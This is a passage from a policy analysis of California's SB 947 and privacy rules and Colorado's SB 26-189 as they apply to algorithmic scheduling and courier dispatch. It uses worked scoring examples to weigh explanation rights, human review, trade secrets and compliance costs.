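California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed four laws on workplace AI on 30 September 2026. One of them, SB 947 (the No Robo Bosses Act), regulates automated decisions. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes the other three, which have little to do with schedules. One covers layoff notices, one restricts surveillance that infers emotions or collects nervous-system data, and one covers surveillance in workplace bathrooms. The table compares SB 947 with two other sets of rules that relate more closely to scheduling.

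| Rules | Start | Do they reach schedules or dispatch? | Main rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 947 | July 2027 | Only through a few general bans | Human review and notice of discipline or dismissal |
| California privacy rules | January 2027 | Yes, if no person is meaningfully involved | Notice and information about how the tool works |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | January 2027 | Perhaps, if the schedule materially affects pay | Notice, correction of data and limited human review |

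The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), defines an automated decision system broadly enough to include software that recommends shifts. But its main protections apply only to disciplinary and termination decisions. An employer can't rely solely on software for these decisions. If the employer relies mainly on software, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the employee afterwards. The employee can then ask for a description of her own data that the system used, but not for the rule that turned the data into a decision.

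Suppose a program rates Denise as unreliable and cuts her from 22 hours a week to 12. The law doesn't define "disciplinary", so she could argue that the cut was a punishment, while the store would call it ordinary scheduling. If the store fired her based on the same score, the law would clearly apply.

A few bans apply to every use of such software, including scheduling. An employer can't use it to break labour law, to infer protected characteristics such as religion or disability, or to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it. A program that gave fewer hours to likely union supporters would therefore be illegal, but someone would have to show that it was doing this to enforce the ban.

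The law was narrowed before it reached the governor. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that earlier versions also covered deactivation, the closing of a platform worker's account, and would have given workers a copy of up to 12 months of their data. The final version covers employees, but most app-based drivers in California are legally contractors. It also doesn't require employers to give notice before they start using a system. The law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) traces that omission to Newsom's veto of a similar bill in 2025, when he called advance notice overly burdensome.

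California's privacy rules apply more directly to scheduling but have drawn less attention. They took effect on 1 January 2026, and employers have until January 2027 to comply with the provisions on automated decisions. Akin Gump, another law firm, lists "allocation or assignment of work" among the decisions the rules cover. Before using an automated tool for these decisions, a business must explain how the tool works, which data influence its output and how the business uses that output.

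There are two large gaps. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which wrote the rules, says they apply only to decisions made without human involvement. Denise's manager changes two shifts and approves the rest, so her store could argue that the rules don't cover her schedule. A manager who approves every draft without reading it shouldn't count as human involvement, because under the rules a reviewer must analyse the output and have the authority to change it. But the employer decides first whether its own review is good enough. Commenting on a draft of the rules, the privacy group EPIC warned that workers would have no way to challenge this judgement, because nobody would have to tell them about the tool.

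Workers also generally have a right to opt out of automated decisions, but Ogletree Deakins describes an exception for tools that a business uses solely to assign work or set pay. The exception applies only if the tool works for the business's purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A program designed to minimize wages would meet the first condition if it did so reliably.

Among the main new state laws of 2026, Colorado's is the only other one that might cover schedules. Connecticut's, like Colorado's, centres on telling job applicants about automated tools, according to MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes "routine scheduling", but only as an example of decisions that don't materially influence things such as pay or access to a job. A program that moves Denise from Tuesday to Wednesday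 is probably exempt, but one that cuts ten hours from her week influences her pay, so she could reasonably argue that the law covers it.

If she is right, the store would have to describe the software's role within 30 days and offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer couldn't default to the software's output. Only the attorney general enforces the law, so Denise couldn't sue under it. Littler reads the scheduling exemption more broadly. It also notes that the law excludes independent contractors, so the law wouldn't help Tomasz either.

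### Does an explanation change what the system optimizes?

Suppose Tomasz's platform gives each order to the courier with the highest score, calculated as

10 × acceptance rate − minutes to the restaurant

Tomasz accepts 70% of offers and is three minutes away, so he scores 7 − 3 = 4. Ana accepts 95% and is five minutes away, so she scores 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 and gets the order.

Tomasz asks for an explanation and learns that he lost the job because of his past refusals and would have won it with an acceptance rate of 80%. He starts taking deliveries he used to refuse. The explanation is accurate and useful, but its main effect is to make him serve the platform's objective better. If all couriers react this way, none gains an advantage over the others, and the platform can fill unattractive jobs without raising the fee.

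A human review may not help either. The reviewer checks the figures, confirms that 4.5 is more than 4 and upholds the decision. She would catch a wrong input, such as refusals that Tomasz never made but the app recorded when it crashed. His true rate might then be 78%, and he should have got the order with a score of 4.8. But she has no reason to ask why the acceptance rate counts for ten points instead of five, even though Tomasz would have won at five. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), an unsigned blog post, makes the same criticism of California's law, that the scoring and ranking continue and a person only has to agree with the result.

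The best argument for disclosure is that people other than the worker can use what is disclosed. A union can't bargain over the ten points until it knows about them. In Italy, where the law forbids penalizing food couriers for refusals, the formula would be almost complete proof of a violation. Tomasz's explanation would then not help him individually, but it could win a case for every courier in the city. The unions in the Bologna case didn't have Deliveroo's formula and won partly because the judge held the company's silence against it, which few claimants can count on.

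This argument depends on there being a union, a regulator or a law that makes some objectives illegal. If the law allows a platform to favour couriers who accept every job, and the couriers can't bargain, the platform can disclose its formula and keep using it.

Review is most clearly valuable when the decision is rare and serious. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. Restoring an account quickly matters a great deal to the worker who lost it, regardless of what the system optimizes.

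Mandatory review can also change how the system behaves by making some decisions more expensive. Suppose leaving a fraudulent account open costs a platform $200, while suspending an honest courier costs it nothing because others are waiting to take their place. The platform then gains by suspending anyone with even a 1% chance of being a fraud. If a person must first spend $40 worth of time reviewing each case, suspension pays only when the chance is above 20%. The platform still minimizes its own costs, but far fewer honest couriers lose their accounts. Mandatory review doesn't affect dispatch this way, because nobody has to review an order before the software assigns it.

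### Trade secrets and cost

Companies object that revealing their formulas would help competitors and let workers game the system. If Tomasz knew how much accepting offers counted, he could accept every one and then cancel the bad ones. But the platform could count cancellations too, so the risk of gaming is a weak reason to hide a dispatch rule. It is a better reason to hide the details of fraud detection, because a dishonest user could learn from them exactly what to avoid.

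In a 2025 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms the person can understand. If the company thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice added that it can be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. For example, a company could tell Tomasz that he would have got the order with an acceptance rate of 80%. That would give him what he needs without revealing the formula, although a union that collected enough such answers could work out the weights. Colorado's protection is much weaker, because companies can withhold trade secrets as long as they say they are doing so.

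The other objection is cost. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 over compliance costs and possible penalties, Xinhua reports. Reviewing a single dispatch decision can cost nearly as much as the job pays. A reviewer who earns $24 an hour and takes 15 minutes costs $6, while the delivery may pay the courier $8. But if couriers contested 1% of 10,000 deliveries a day, the reviews would cost $600, or 6 cents per delivery. Reviews become a serious expense only if couriers contest a large share of decisions, which would suggest a problem with the system. Documentation burdens small employers more, because it costs about the same for 20 workers as for 20,000.

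No good study yet shows whether disclosure changes how platforms assign work. Because some countries missed the deadline to adopt the directive, researchers can compare couriers' waiting times and hourly pay there with those in the four countries that adopted it. They would need to separate couriers who became employees from those who stayed self-employed, since paying employees for waiting time could change how platforms assign work even if nobody asked for an explanation. The comparison would miss the effect of disclosure if a platform changed its software across Europe all at once.
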